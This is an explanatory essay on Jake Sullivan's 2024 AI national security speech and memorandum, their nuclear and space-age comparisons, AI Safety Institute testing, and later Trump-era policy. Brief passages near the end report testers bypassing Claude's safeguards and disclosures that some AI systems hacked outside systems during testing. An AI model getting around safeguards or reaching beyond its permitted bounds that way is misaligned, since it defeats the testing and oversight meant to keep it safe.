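# Jake Sullivan's 2024 comparison of AI with the nuclear and space ages

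## What did Sullivan say about nuclear weapons, space flight and AI?

On 24 October 2024 Jake Sullivan, National Security Adviser to President Joe Biden, announced the first US national security memorandum on artificial intelligence in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington. In the memorandum (NSM-25), Biden instructed military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most capable AI systems quickly, limited how they could use them, and ordered steps to protect the American lead over rivals such as China. President Donald Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026.

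In the speech, Sullivan mentioned nuclear weapons and space flight mainly to explain how AI differs from them. The similarities he described are mostly between periods of history. The published text therefore only partly supports the speech's reputation for likening AI to the early nuclear and space ages.

### The order behind the memorandum

The National Security Adviser heads the staff of the National Security Council, which the president uses to settle foreign and defense policy with senior officials. According to the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, the staff coordinates policy among the agencies. The adviser does not command the Pentagon or the intelligence services, but can run the process that leads to a presidential instruction. Biden assigned Sullivan to run such a process in October 2023.

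Biden assigned this work in Executive Order 14110, his broad order on AI, which the Federal Register published on 1 November 2023. Section 4.8 gave Sullivan and the deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to submit a proposed memorandum. It was to guide agencies in adopting AI, set out risk-management practices for uses that might affect people's rights or safety, and direct action against adversaries' use of AI. The deadline was 26 July 2024, and the council's staff met it, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

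Biden took about three more months to sign. Breaking Defense's *Clear guardrails mean faster progress on AI* (2024) reports that Sullivan told the university audience he and Biden had gone "back and forth" over the draft. Biden had asked him how anyone could be confident that agencies would enforce the standards in a crisis. The memorandum remained after the order that produced it was revoked. By the end of January 2025, the Federal Register (2025) had published Trump's instruction to review everything that agencies had done under the "revoked" order.

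In a national security memorandum, the president assigns tasks and deadlines to executive branch agencies. It does not make law for private companies, and it cannot provide money that Congress has not approved. On a White House press call the day before the speech, a reporter asked whether the administration meant to make AI companies' voluntary safety commitments binding. A senior official replied that Congress was still considering proposals, and that the emphasis here was on "making commitments ourselves as a government." The memorandum was nearly 40 pages long, with a classified annex on threats from adversaries. A companion document, the Framework, listed the uses of AI that the government prohibited and the "high-impact" uses that needed extra care.

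The same official said Sullivan would address "rising military and intelligence professionals" because they would carry out the strategy. His host was the National War College, one of the university's schools, which draws students from all the armed services and from civilian departments and describes its mission as preparing them for high-level policy and command posts. The choice of audience was also practical. Most of the memorandum's deadlines fell after Biden would leave office, as McKenzie (2024) pointed out in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security*, and many of the people in the hall would still be in government then.

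### Eisenhower and the War College

Sullivan began with the founding of the college. He recounted that a few months after the Second World War, General Dwight Eisenhower wrote to fellow military leaders to propose a school whose primary function would be "to develop doctrine rather than to accept and follow prescribed doctrine." Doctrine means the agreed principles by which military forces plan and fight. Sullivan said this idea had guided the college ever since, through the postwar overhaul of government that created the National Security Council, the Cold War strategies of containment and détente, and the campaign against terrorism. "Now it's your turn," he told the students, saying that AI would define the future and that the country must "once again" develop new capabilities, tools and doctrine.

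Eisenhower's original is a memorandum of 28 January 1946 to the commandant of the Army and Navy Staff College, the wartime forerunner of the National War College. Breslin-Smith (2017), in *The National War College*, quotes it at length. Eisenhower wrote that developing doctrine should be "one of its primary functions," so Sullivan slightly overstated the claim, but his failure to mention the atomic bomb matters more. Breslin-Smith, who taught at the college for fourteen years, lists atomic weapons first among the technologies that forced new thinking in Washington in the late 1940s, followed by missiles, faster aircraft and new forms of communication. Sullivan instead described the period by the fall of Nazi Germany, the rebuilding of nations, the start of the Cold War and the reckoning with the Holocaust.

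A listener who knows the period will probably supply it anyway, which may be part of why the speech left the impression it did. Retellings also changed other details. An article in the trade magazine Security Management, *How the Biden Administration's New National Security Memo on AI*, described the opening as a reference to "the Eisenhower doctrine," a 1957 policy toward the Middle East that is unrelated to the War College.

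### Three ways in which AI differs

Sullivan said that since taking office he had had to grapple with what makes AI so potentially transformative and "what makes it different from other technological leaps." His examples of those leaps ranged "from electrification to nuclear weapons to space flight to the Internet."

The word "other" puts AI in the same class as the four, but the rest of the passage and the three points Sullivan made next are about how AI differs from them.

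Sullivan started with the speed of AI, whose frontier he said was advancing more rapidly than "we've seen with other technologies." His example was predicting the structures of proteins, which matter for medicine because a protein's shape governs how it interacts with other molecules. He said that up to 2018, humanity had worked out around 150,000 structures, sometimes after years of work with advanced microscopes and X-rays. Google DeepMind then showed that AI could predict structures without laboratory work, and by 2022 the same team had released predictions for hundreds of millions of proteins, nearly all those known to science. Sullivan asked the audience to imagine that pace in their own fields, "from nuclear physics to rocketry to stealth." He mentioned nuclear physics and rocketry here as sciences that AI might speed up, not as precedents for AI. He added that an AI application the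 government was working on that day could look fundamentally different six weeks later.

Sullivan called the degree of uncertainty about AI's future unprecedented. He had spent four years asking scientists, company heads and civil society advocates what to expect, and they disagreed widely. Some believed that AI capabilities would keep growing exponentially, with drastic change possible "well within this decade." Others thought that progress had reached a plateau or soon would, or at least that it would slow considerably. They argued that what would matter for the foreseeable future was the "last-mile work" of applying existing capabilities. Sullivan did not pick a side. He concluded that his job was to make sure the government was ready for every scenario along the spectrum, in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond.

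His last point was that private companies were leading the development of AI. He said that many of the technological leaps of the previous 80 years had come from public research, funding and procurement, and that the government had taken "an early and critical role" in shaping fields from nuclear physics and space exploration to personal computing and the Internet. The Defense Department and other agencies had funded a large share of AI work in the twentieth century, but companies had driven most of the last decade's progress. Sullivan mostly welcomed this, because American firms had given the country a national security lead and taxpayers did not have to pay the full cost of training AI systems. But he saw a "healthy tension" between private leadership and the government's need to keep markets open, protect civil liberties, make sure that advanced systems were safe, and stop others from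 using AI to undercut national security.

Sullivan drew a definite historical comparison with nuclear weapons and space flight only in the last contrast, about who leads development. He said the government had shaped those technologies from early on but had mostly not done so with AI. He gave no figures for how fast bombs or rockets had developed when he discussed speed. When he discussed uncertainty, he did not describe what experts had expected of atomic energy in 1945 or of space flight in 1957.

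### Where the speech draws a likeness

Sullivan's broadest comparison is in the Eisenhower story. After 1945 the country built new institutions and strategies for a new era, and Sullivan argued that in 2024 it had to do so again. He returned to this point at the end, when he asked the audience to keep updating "our AI doctrine" and offered the past as proof that they could.

Sullivan made a smaller comparison in his passage on speed, likening his audience's limited foresight to that of people in the late 1940s. He said AI might change areas of competition that nobody could yet picture, just as the early Cold Warriors "could not really have imagined today's cyber operations."

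The third concerns the risk of losing a lead. Sullivan said America was building a meaningful advantage in AI, but "our lead is not guaranteed," and rivals were persistently trying to leapfrog American military and intelligence capabilities. Having the best models would not be enough if competitors put theirs to use sooner; he compared this to a team that has the best players but loses because it never fields them. He warned that AI could erode decades-old advantages in space and undersea operations, and that a risk of strategic surprise remained, meaning a sudden gain by a rival that the government is unprepared for. This may remind readers of the Soviet atomic test of 1949 or Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, though Sullivan mentioned neither.

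The rest of the speech, more than half of it, covered the memorandum's three lines of effort. On securing American leadership in AI, Sullivan spoke of visas for foreign scientists, chips, electricity, research money and protection against espionage. On using AI in national security, he described faster purchasing from AI companies, shared computing resources and the Framework's rules. On strengthening partnerships abroad, he listed declarations, summits and a first meeting between American and Chinese experts on AI risk in Geneva that May. Nuclear weapons and space flight barely come up in this part of the speech, and he discussed the talks with China without mentioning nuclear arms control. The only past technology he held up as an example to follow was the railroad, whose early safety standards, he said, had let trains run faster.

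### How it came to be read as a comparison

The reading that Sullivan called AI similar to nuclear and space technology goes back at least to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS wrote that Sullivan "explicitly compared" the AI revolution to earlier transformative national security technologies "such as nuclear and space." That is strictly true, since pointing out differences is a form of comparison, but most readers will take it to mean that he called them alike.

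CSIS also had better evidence for its reading than the speech. In answering a question about the historical precedent for such a document, it reported that government officials had said some early American strategy papers on nuclear and space technology directly inspired the memorandum. CSIS gave the example of NSC-68, the 1950 paper that urged a large military build-up, but called the analogy imperfect because the AI memorandum did not call for a massive arms build-up. The memorandum therefore did draw on nuclear and space precedents as models for a kind of document, but we can infer little from this about what Sullivan told the War College.

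At an event that December, recorded in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, came closer to likening AI directly to nuclear and space technology. Gregory Allen of CSIS suggested that the memorandum echoed NSC-68 and early military papers on space. Buchanan declined to rank it with those documents, but said that it explicitly treated AI as "a technology on par with those previous ones." He then drew Sullivan's contrast more strongly, saying that AI was the first revolutionary technology that the Defense Department had not funded. Near the beginning of the memorandum (White House, 2024), Biden recalls how national security institutions "historically triumphed during eras of technological transition," and lists submarines, aircraft, space systems and cyber tools among the results. The technologies he credits them with pioneering include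 nuclear propulsion, radar and GPS, but not the atomic bomb.

Reporters who covered the speech at the time mostly described Sullivan's contrast between AI and earlier technologies, or omitted the comparison. Breaking Defense took Sullivan to mean that adaptability mattered more with AI than it had with nuclear weapons or the Internet, because AI was moving faster and its future was less certain. McKenzie, writing for the American Institute of Physics, quoted his lines on the government's early role in nuclear physics and space exploration, and its absence from most of the recent work on AI. The Japan Times (2024) reported his mention of nuclear physics and rocketry as fields that AI could affect. Nextgov's *Biden signs first national security memorandum focused on AI* (2024) omitted the historical comparison.

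Sullivan repeated the contrast three days before leaving office, in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He said that private companies were developing AI outside government, unlike atomic weapons, space and the Internet. The article also reports that he urged Trump to seek a global AI framework with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, "much like the world did with nuclear weapons." The October text does not draw this similarity between AI and nuclear weapons. Because the quoted words are the reporters' paraphrase, it is not clear whether the parallel was Sullivan's or theirs.

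The published text of Sullivan's October speech contains no phrase about the dawn of a nuclear age or a space age, or anything close to one. That text covers only his prepared remarks, and it stops where he thanks the audience and says that he looks forward to the conversation. *APNSA Sullivan AI Fireside Chat Hosted by National Defense University* (Hinton, 2024), a video of the event filmed for the university, lasts an hour and four minutes (APNSA abbreviates Sullivan's formal title). No public transcript of the conversation seems to exist. Breaking Defense quotes a few remarks that are absent from the official text and presumably come from the conversation, including the one about going back and forth with Biden. Those remarks deal with rules and enforcement. Readers would have to watch the video to find out whether Sullivan said anything more about the nuclear or space age after his prepared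 remarks.

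## What did the comparison justify in the policy on competition?

Biden's case for competing in AI starts from the history in section 1(b) of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where he offers radar, GPS and nuclear propulsion as examples of technology pioneered to gain "a decisive edge." Put together with the rest of section 1 and with Sullivan's speech, the argument runs as follows:

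1. Countries that mastered earlier technological transitions gained power over those that did not.
2. AI is a transition of the same kind.
3. The United States leads in AI but could lose that lead.
4. The government should therefore protect the lead, and put AI to use faster than its rivals do.

Biden's examples only partly support the first step. The United States led in GPS and nuclear propulsion, but Britain and Germany were also developing radar in the 1930s, and the best American wartime radar sets relied on a British invention, the cavity magnetron. All three are also successes. The atomic bomb would have been a more awkward example, because the American monopoly lasted only four years.

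Biden was more confident than Sullivan that AI progress would continue. Sullivan told the War College that experts disagreed about this. In section 1(e), Biden grants that nobody can predict technology with certainty, but says that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating." He lists better algorithms, more efficient hardware, growing investment and larger sets of training data.

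The third step is Biden's warning, in section 1(f), that the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" unless it acts with "responsible speed." In section 3.1 he adds that competitors may soon spend more on research than American developers can match without government support. CSIS noticed that he never names China, but one of his officials did on the call published as the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), saying that failing to adopt AI could expose the country to strategic surprise "by our rivals, such as China."

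The conclusion contains two aims, and a country can achieve one without the other. It can have the best AI companies and still have an army that barely uses their products, which was the danger Sullivan stressed. The history in section 1(b) is little help here, because the government had paid for GPS and nuclear submarines and so did not have to persuade anyone to hand them over.

### Five measures

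Rivalry was Biden's reason for every major measure on competition. What he could order depended more on the fact that companies own the technology.

Biden made admitting skilled foreign AI workers a national security priority and told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use all their legal powers to attract them. Sullivan had 90 days to bring agencies together to speed up visa processing for people working with sensitive technologies, including by narrowing the criteria that trigger extra security checks. There was a Cold War precedent, as the US Army had brought German rocket engineers to America after 1945 for similar reasons. Those engineers worked for the Army, though, while most of the people Biden wanted to attract would work for private companies.

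The policy on chips is closer to that of the Cold War, when the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of reactions from researchers at Georgetown University, explains that chips mattered so much to the plan because frontier models need orders of magnitude more computing power than earlier AI did. Biden told intelligence agencies to find the weak points in the supply chain within 180 days and list the ways foreign actors could disrupt them. He also endorsed the existing export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. According to CSIS, the official reason for the October 2022 controls concentrated on China's military, which some allies had found too narrow for so large a change in trade policy. The memorandum gave them the fuller reason, that Washington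 considered leadership in frontier AI strategically vital in itself.

The comparison helps least with electricity. In the Second World War the government built its own plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford to make material for the bomb. In 2024 companies were building the data centers, and Biden could only ask his chief of staff to "coordinate" faster permits for them and for the power stations, transmission lines and fiber cables they needed. CSIS read "coordinate" as an admission that Congress, states and local governments held most of the authority. The task was also enormous. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, spoke of adding "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years, when the country had about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity.

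Counterintelligence policy rested on both the similarities and the differences between AI and the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and Biden's officials feared similar thefts from AI companies. Biden ordered a review of intelligence priorities within 90 days to better detect such threats. He also asked the committee that screens foreign investment to consider whether a deal would expose methods of training AI. CSIS argued that it makes little sense to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on models that China can steal cheaply. It noted that criminals had broken into the chip designer Nvidia in 2022 and taken design information and the passwords of more than 71,000 employees. The government could not respond as it had with the bomb, by making the science secret and vetting everyone who worked on it. Sullivan instead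 promised the companies timely information about threats.

The policy on procurement follows almost entirely from the difference between AI and the earlier technologies, because the government is a customer for AI. In section 4.1 Biden gave the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI, and gave the group 210 days to recommend changes to the purchasing rules. He wanted simpler procedures, so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete, and he wanted systems that agencies could share. CSIS was doubtful about the results, because officials had known for years that hiring, purchasing and security rules slowed the adoption of AI, and agencies had struggled to reform them.

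### NSC-68 or the space policy of 1958?

*NSC-68*, the National Security Council paper that officials and commentators most often compare with the memorandum, responded to a more acute threat. The Soviet Union tested an atomic device in August 1949, and communists took control of mainland China soon afterward. President Harry Truman ordered a review of strategy in January 1950. *NSC-68* warned in its conclusions that within four or five years the Soviet Union might be able to launch a surprise atomic attack so heavy that the United States would need much larger forces. CFR Education's *Primary Sources from the Cold War* reproduces some of its recommendations, including covert operations to stir up revolt in Soviet satellite states, civil defense, better intelligence, higher taxes and cuts to other federal spending.

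NSC-68 did not say what the build-up would cost. Nitze and Drew (1994), a National Defense University volume with analysis by Paul Nitze, who helped shape the paper, describes how the defense budget grew. The Secretary of Defense wanted to spend no more than $13.5 billion a year. Truman sent the paper back in April 1950 and asked for estimates. North Korea invaded the South in June, and by December Truman had endorsed a defense budget of $48.2 billion.

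CSIS called the parallel imperfect because Biden's memorandum lacked an arms build-up like the one in NSC-68. Funding was another difference. Truman could get funding for NSC-68 once war had changed minds in Congress, whereas Biden signed his memorandum less than two weeks before an election that his party lost. The two papers were more alike in purpose. Dean Acheson, Truman's Secretary of State, said NSC-68 was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into a decision it would then carry out. Biden was also trying to move a reluctant bureaucracy, but mostly in public, while NSC-68 stayed secret until 1975.

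An early paper on space fits the AI memorandum better in several respects. President Eisenhower approved the National Security Council's *Preliminary U.S. Policy on Outer Space* (NSC 5814/1) in 1958, ten months after Sputnik. The paper was called preliminary because people were only beginning to understand what space would mean. It stated that any use of space, however peaceful in purpose, might have some military application, a problem now called dual use. It acknowledged that spending decisions would rest on limited knowledge, and concluded that the stakes justified backing research that might fail. It predicted that legal rules would develop gradually from experience. Its objective was to make the United States "a recognized leader" in the field, and it proposed scientific cooperation with other countries, including the Soviet Union.

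Sullivan's approach resembled NSC 5814/1, the 1958 space paper. Both combined a drive for leadership with deep uncertainty, rules that officials would keep revising, and an offer to talk to the main rival. But NSC 5814/1 stated that the Soviet Union had surpassed the United States in space, and advised choosing some projects for their psychological effect on world opinion, whereas Biden was defending a lead. The paper also fails as a precedent where NSC-68 does, because its tentative launch schedule lists only government vehicles, nearly all run by the Army, Navy or Air Force. Eisenhower's advisers had to decide how much to build, while Biden's had to decide how to deal with the companies that were building. CSIS names no particular space paper among those that inspired the memorandum, so the resemblance to NSC 5814/1 may be a coincidence.

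### Does talk of a race make things worse?

Some researchers had objected to this way of thinking years earlier. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that even the language of a race is dangerous, because governments and companies that believe they are in one may cut corners on safety and stop cooperating. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, denied that an AI arms race existed, but thought that countries that believed in one might rush their testing and deploy unsafe systems.

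The objection applies to the third step of Biden's argument. A Chinese official could use the same reasoning about the United States to urge Beijing to move faster, and each side's haste would then confirm the other's fears. NSC-68 shows how quickly a warning about a rival can lead to spending once a crisis arrives.

Sullivan did not answer these critics directly in his prepared remarks. He came closest when he described an age in which the United States must "compete vigorously" and also work with others on problems no country can solve alone. He said Washington should always be willing to discuss AI with China, to understand risks and "counter misperceptions." He also thought careful rules would speed up adoption, so safety and competition would seldom conflict.

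This is a reasonable reply to the charge that he wanted a race whatever the risks. Much of what he asked for, such as better logistics software and quicker purchasing, also would not obviously frighten anyone. But the reply is weaker where safety does take extra time. Sullivan warned his audience that rivals were unlikely to accept the same principles, and told them to adopt AI "fast." An officer who took both remarks seriously would have a reason to hurry through a test. The disagreement is about whether commanders would still follow the rules when they think the other side is ahead, which is close to the question Biden had asked Sullivan about a crisis.

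### From the export rule to NSPM-11

In the speech, Sullivan previewed a "new global approach to AI diffusion." It would control exports of the most advanced chips, keep less powerful computing widely available, and set security standards for partnerships between American companies and foreign countries. The Commerce Department published the resulting Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. Under the framework, eighteen close allies and partners could buy advanced chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained barred from buying them.

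On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it and told officials not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The older controls on China were separate and did not end with it. Sullivan had justified the policy partly as a way to win over countries that might otherwise choose Chinese technology, but his successors thought the limits would drive those countries away. Both sides accepted that America was in a contest with China, but they disagreed about whether it would win by restricting chip exports or by selling more chips abroad.

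In June 2026 Trump replaced the memorandum itself with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He accepts Biden's premise and states it more strongly, placing AI "among the most transformative technologies to national security" in American history. He also keeps much of the program. Agencies have 120 days to revise their purchasing so they can quickly adopt the newest models from several vendors. Companies that want help with security can get threat intelligence, staff vetting and joint exercises. The help also covers "distillation attacks," in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

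Trump's version omits Biden's account of the history and the sections on visas and data center permits. Trump had dealt with data center permits in a separate order in July 2025, so leaving them out doesn't mean he had lost interest. He blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for dangerous dependence on single vendors. His additions include a reserve of outside AI experts the government can call on and a test range for national security uses.

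Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC accuses Trump of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Both descriptions have some merit, but the first makes Biden's policy sound slower than it was meant to be. Sullivan had wanted agencies to use the most advanced systems just after companies developed them.

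The larger break with Biden's policy concerns who controls the technology. Biden had treated AI companies as partners whose cooperation the government needed to win. Under section 2(c) of NSPM-11, agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the military depends on. Under section 3(b), they must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

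### When the supplier sets conditions

Trump names no company in NSPM-11, but a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows what such terms concern. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

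Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

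Quite the same dispute could not have happened over the bomb. Private firms such as DuPont ran wartime nuclear plants, but the government owned the plants and the weapons, and no contractor could set conditions on their use. An AI company sells access to a product that it designed, can keep changing, and may also sell to millions of other customers. The Pentagon has reason to worry about relying on such a product in war, and Anthropic has reason to care what its product does. A government that punishes suppliers for setting conditions may also find fewer of them willing to deal with it. Sullivan's remedies for the tension between private leadership and public duties were mostly ways for companies and the government to work together, and they offered little guidance for when the two want different things. The dispute also conflicts with the goal that Biden and Trump shared, because a designation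 meant to protect the military's supply chain can cut the military off from one of the country's leading AI developers.

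## What did the comparison justify on safety and the AI Safety Institute?

Sullivan took his precedent for safety from the railroads, not from the nuclear or space ages. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he told the War College. He argued that people are slower to try a system when they doubt it is safe and reliable, so tests and clear rules would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI sooner. Early standards had made the railroads faster, he said, by increasing "certainty, confidence, and compatibility."

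An official had made a related point on the White House press call the day before, saying that agencies experimented less when they did not know what the legal rules allowed. CSIS attributed this to career risk. Staff in a large bureaucracy worry about breaking a rule they have never heard of, so a list of forbidden uses and a procedure for approving risky ones make them more willing to try the rest.

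### Did safety standards make trains faster?

Safety standards did help trains run faster, but later than Sullivan implied, and it took a law to spread them. The first American passenger railroads opened around 1830. For the next forty years, brakemen slowed trains by climbing from car to car and turning a hand brake on each one. George Westinghouse's air brake, patented in 1869, let the engineer brake the whole train from the locomotive, and a train that can stop sooner can safely run faster. Compatibility mattered because railroads hauled one another's cars, and a car without an air line cut off the brakes of every car behind it. But many companies delayed refitting their freight cars because of the cost. In the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, Congress required power brakes and automatic couplers on interstate railroads, and regulators extended the deadline into 1900.

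The railroads therefore support Sullivan's claim that safety can bring speed, but they are an awkward precedent for a voluntary system. The air brake also made trains safer directly, while a test can only reveal a danger in an AI model that somebody then has to deal with. If the danger is serious enough, the sensible response is to slow down.

Biden's officials allowed for this in the Framework, their rules for the government's own use of AI. It applied to every kind of AI in national security work, not only frontier models. It banned some uses, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech. For high-impact uses, agencies had 180 days to adopt minimum safeguards. They also had to keep an inventory of their AI and train the people who used it. According to CSIS, an agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards where they would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations,"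 but could not delegate that power and had to review every waiver yearly. Sullivan had said that high standards of accountability "will not slow us down," but agencies would need such a waiver only if the standards sometimes did.

### What Biden asked of AISI

In section 3.3 of the memorandum, Biden appeals to history. He credits the United States with leading the world in both new capabilities and "the tests, standards, and norms" behind their reliable use, and concludes that AI "should be no different." He gives no examples, and the nuclear record would have been a mixed one. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program after World War II, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress broke it up in 1974, partly because the two jobs conflicted.

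For AI, Biden gave the central role to the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. AISI became the government's main contact for developers willing to have their models tested. It led the unclassified tests, while agencies with secret knowledge ran classified ones. Any agency that tested a model for safety had to share the results with AISI within 30 days. These were the main tasks and deadlines, counted from 24 October 2024:

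| Agency | Task | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Develop rapid classified tests of whether models could aid cyberattacks | 120 |
| Energy Department | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | 120 |
| AISI | Pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release | 180 |
| AISI | Issue guidance for developers and recommend benchmarks | 180 |
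| Energy Department | Complete its first evaluations of a frontier model | 180 |
| AISI and Energy Department | Report findings to the president | 270, then yearly |

AISI was to test models before release to see whether they could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other models able to do these things. If a model's capabilities could seriously harm the public, AISI was to tell the developer and recommend remedies, which the developer could ignore.

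On the press call, a senior official described the memorandum as "a formal charter" for AISI. The description made sense because the Commerce Department had set up the institute in 2023 without a law from Congress defining its job. AISI had already issued guidance and signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Biden now gave it specific duties, a recognized position among the agencies and a yearly report to the president, all of which a later president could withdraw.

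The new system could do little directly for the officers whose caution Sullivan wanted to overcome. Biden excluded AISI from judging whether an AI system suited military or intelligence work, and left that judgment to the agency that wanted to use it. An officer planning supply routes needs to know whether the software gets the routes right, and testing whether it can help someone make a nerve agent does not show that.

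### How the government controlled the atom

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. Under the act, the government owned all fissionable material in the country, and the new Atomic Energy Commission controlled its production and use. The act also created a legal category called restricted data, which covered information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using it to generate power. This information was secret from the start unless the commission released it.

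AISI had no comparable powers. It could not compel a test or block a release, and it owned none of the technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is a closer model for a private industry. In it, Congress let companies build and run reactors, but only with a government license. Since 1984, private companies have also needed a federal license to launch rockets. If the United States had treated AI like either industry, a developer would have needed permission to release a frontier model.

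Biden could not create such a licensing system by memorandum. His 2023 executive order had gone somewhat further, using an existing defense production law to make developers of the largest models report the results of their own safety tests. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, which left only the voluntary part.

### Where nuclear institutions come in

The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, had a direct part in the plan because AI might spread nuclear secrets. That would be a danger whether or not AI resembled the bomb. Testers who ask a model how to build a nuclear weapon need to know the right answer to judge the reply, and much of that answer is secret. Biden therefore told the department to develop facilities where testers could use restricted data. It was to complete its first evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model, and also to test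 modified versions, since someone might retrain a model to make it more capable.

The department also had to recommend any steps needed to protect restricted data under the 1954 act. A model might work out a classified design from published physics, without a leak. The government has long maintained that the law covers such information whoever produces it, which would give it a power over AI answers about nuclear weapons that it lacks over AI in general. The extent of that power is unsettled. In 1979 the government won a temporary order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb written without access to classified documents. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

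The Framework barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Defense Department had already adopted this rule in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, and Biden and Xi agreed on a similar principle three weeks after Sullivan's speech. The rule still allowed AI to help with nuclear command, for example by analyzing warnings of an attack, as long as people kept their part in the critical steps.

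### Was voluntary testing enough?

Sullivan said that probably no other technology would be more critical to national security in the years ahead. If he was right, it seems odd to let companies decide whether the government may examine a model before the public gets it. On the press call, officials replied that Congress was considering binding rules and that the memorandum dealt with the government's own commitments. This did not answer the objection, because rules about how an agency uses AI cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

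A better defense of voluntary testing was that companies may show more to an institute that cannot punish them, and that in 2024 the tests were too new for anyone to know what a passing score should be. Voluntary testing was a reasonable way to learn, but it is harder to defend as a permanent arrangement for models that keep getting more capable.

Critics were making that case two years later. The Federation of American Scientists objected in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims still relied entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they selected. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Taylor argued that the ability to check AI was not growing as fast as its capabilities. Taylor, who had set up AISI's successor at NIST, pointed to disclosures that summer that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside systems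 during testing.

### From AISI to CAISI

Within two months of the speech, AISI had published results from tests it ran with its British counterpart on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then on OpenAI's o1. The American testers got around Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods. In their cyber tests, o1 solved more of 40 public challenges than any model they compared it with. The memorandum did not lead to the Claude test, because Anthropic had released the model two days before Biden signed it. Companies were evidently willing to cooperate, but there is no public sign that either test delayed a release.

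On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He kept it as the industry's main contact for testing, but told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess rival countries' AI. Testing became partly a tool of the competition with China. That September CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones.

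Trump turned to the cyber risks of new models a year later, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using the order to create any mandatory license.

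The order kept Biden's voluntary principle, but it covered only cyber capabilities and put the NSA in charge of the most important decision. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), earlier drafts called for a longer and stricter review.

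Trump withdrew AISI's charter three days later with NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Section 3(f) rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance," which appears to include the Framework. NSPM-11's published text mentions neither AISI nor CAISI and contains no rule on nuclear weapons. Trump ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, but EPIC objected that NSPM-11 itself offered nothing to replace the Framework's lists of prohibited and high-impact uses.

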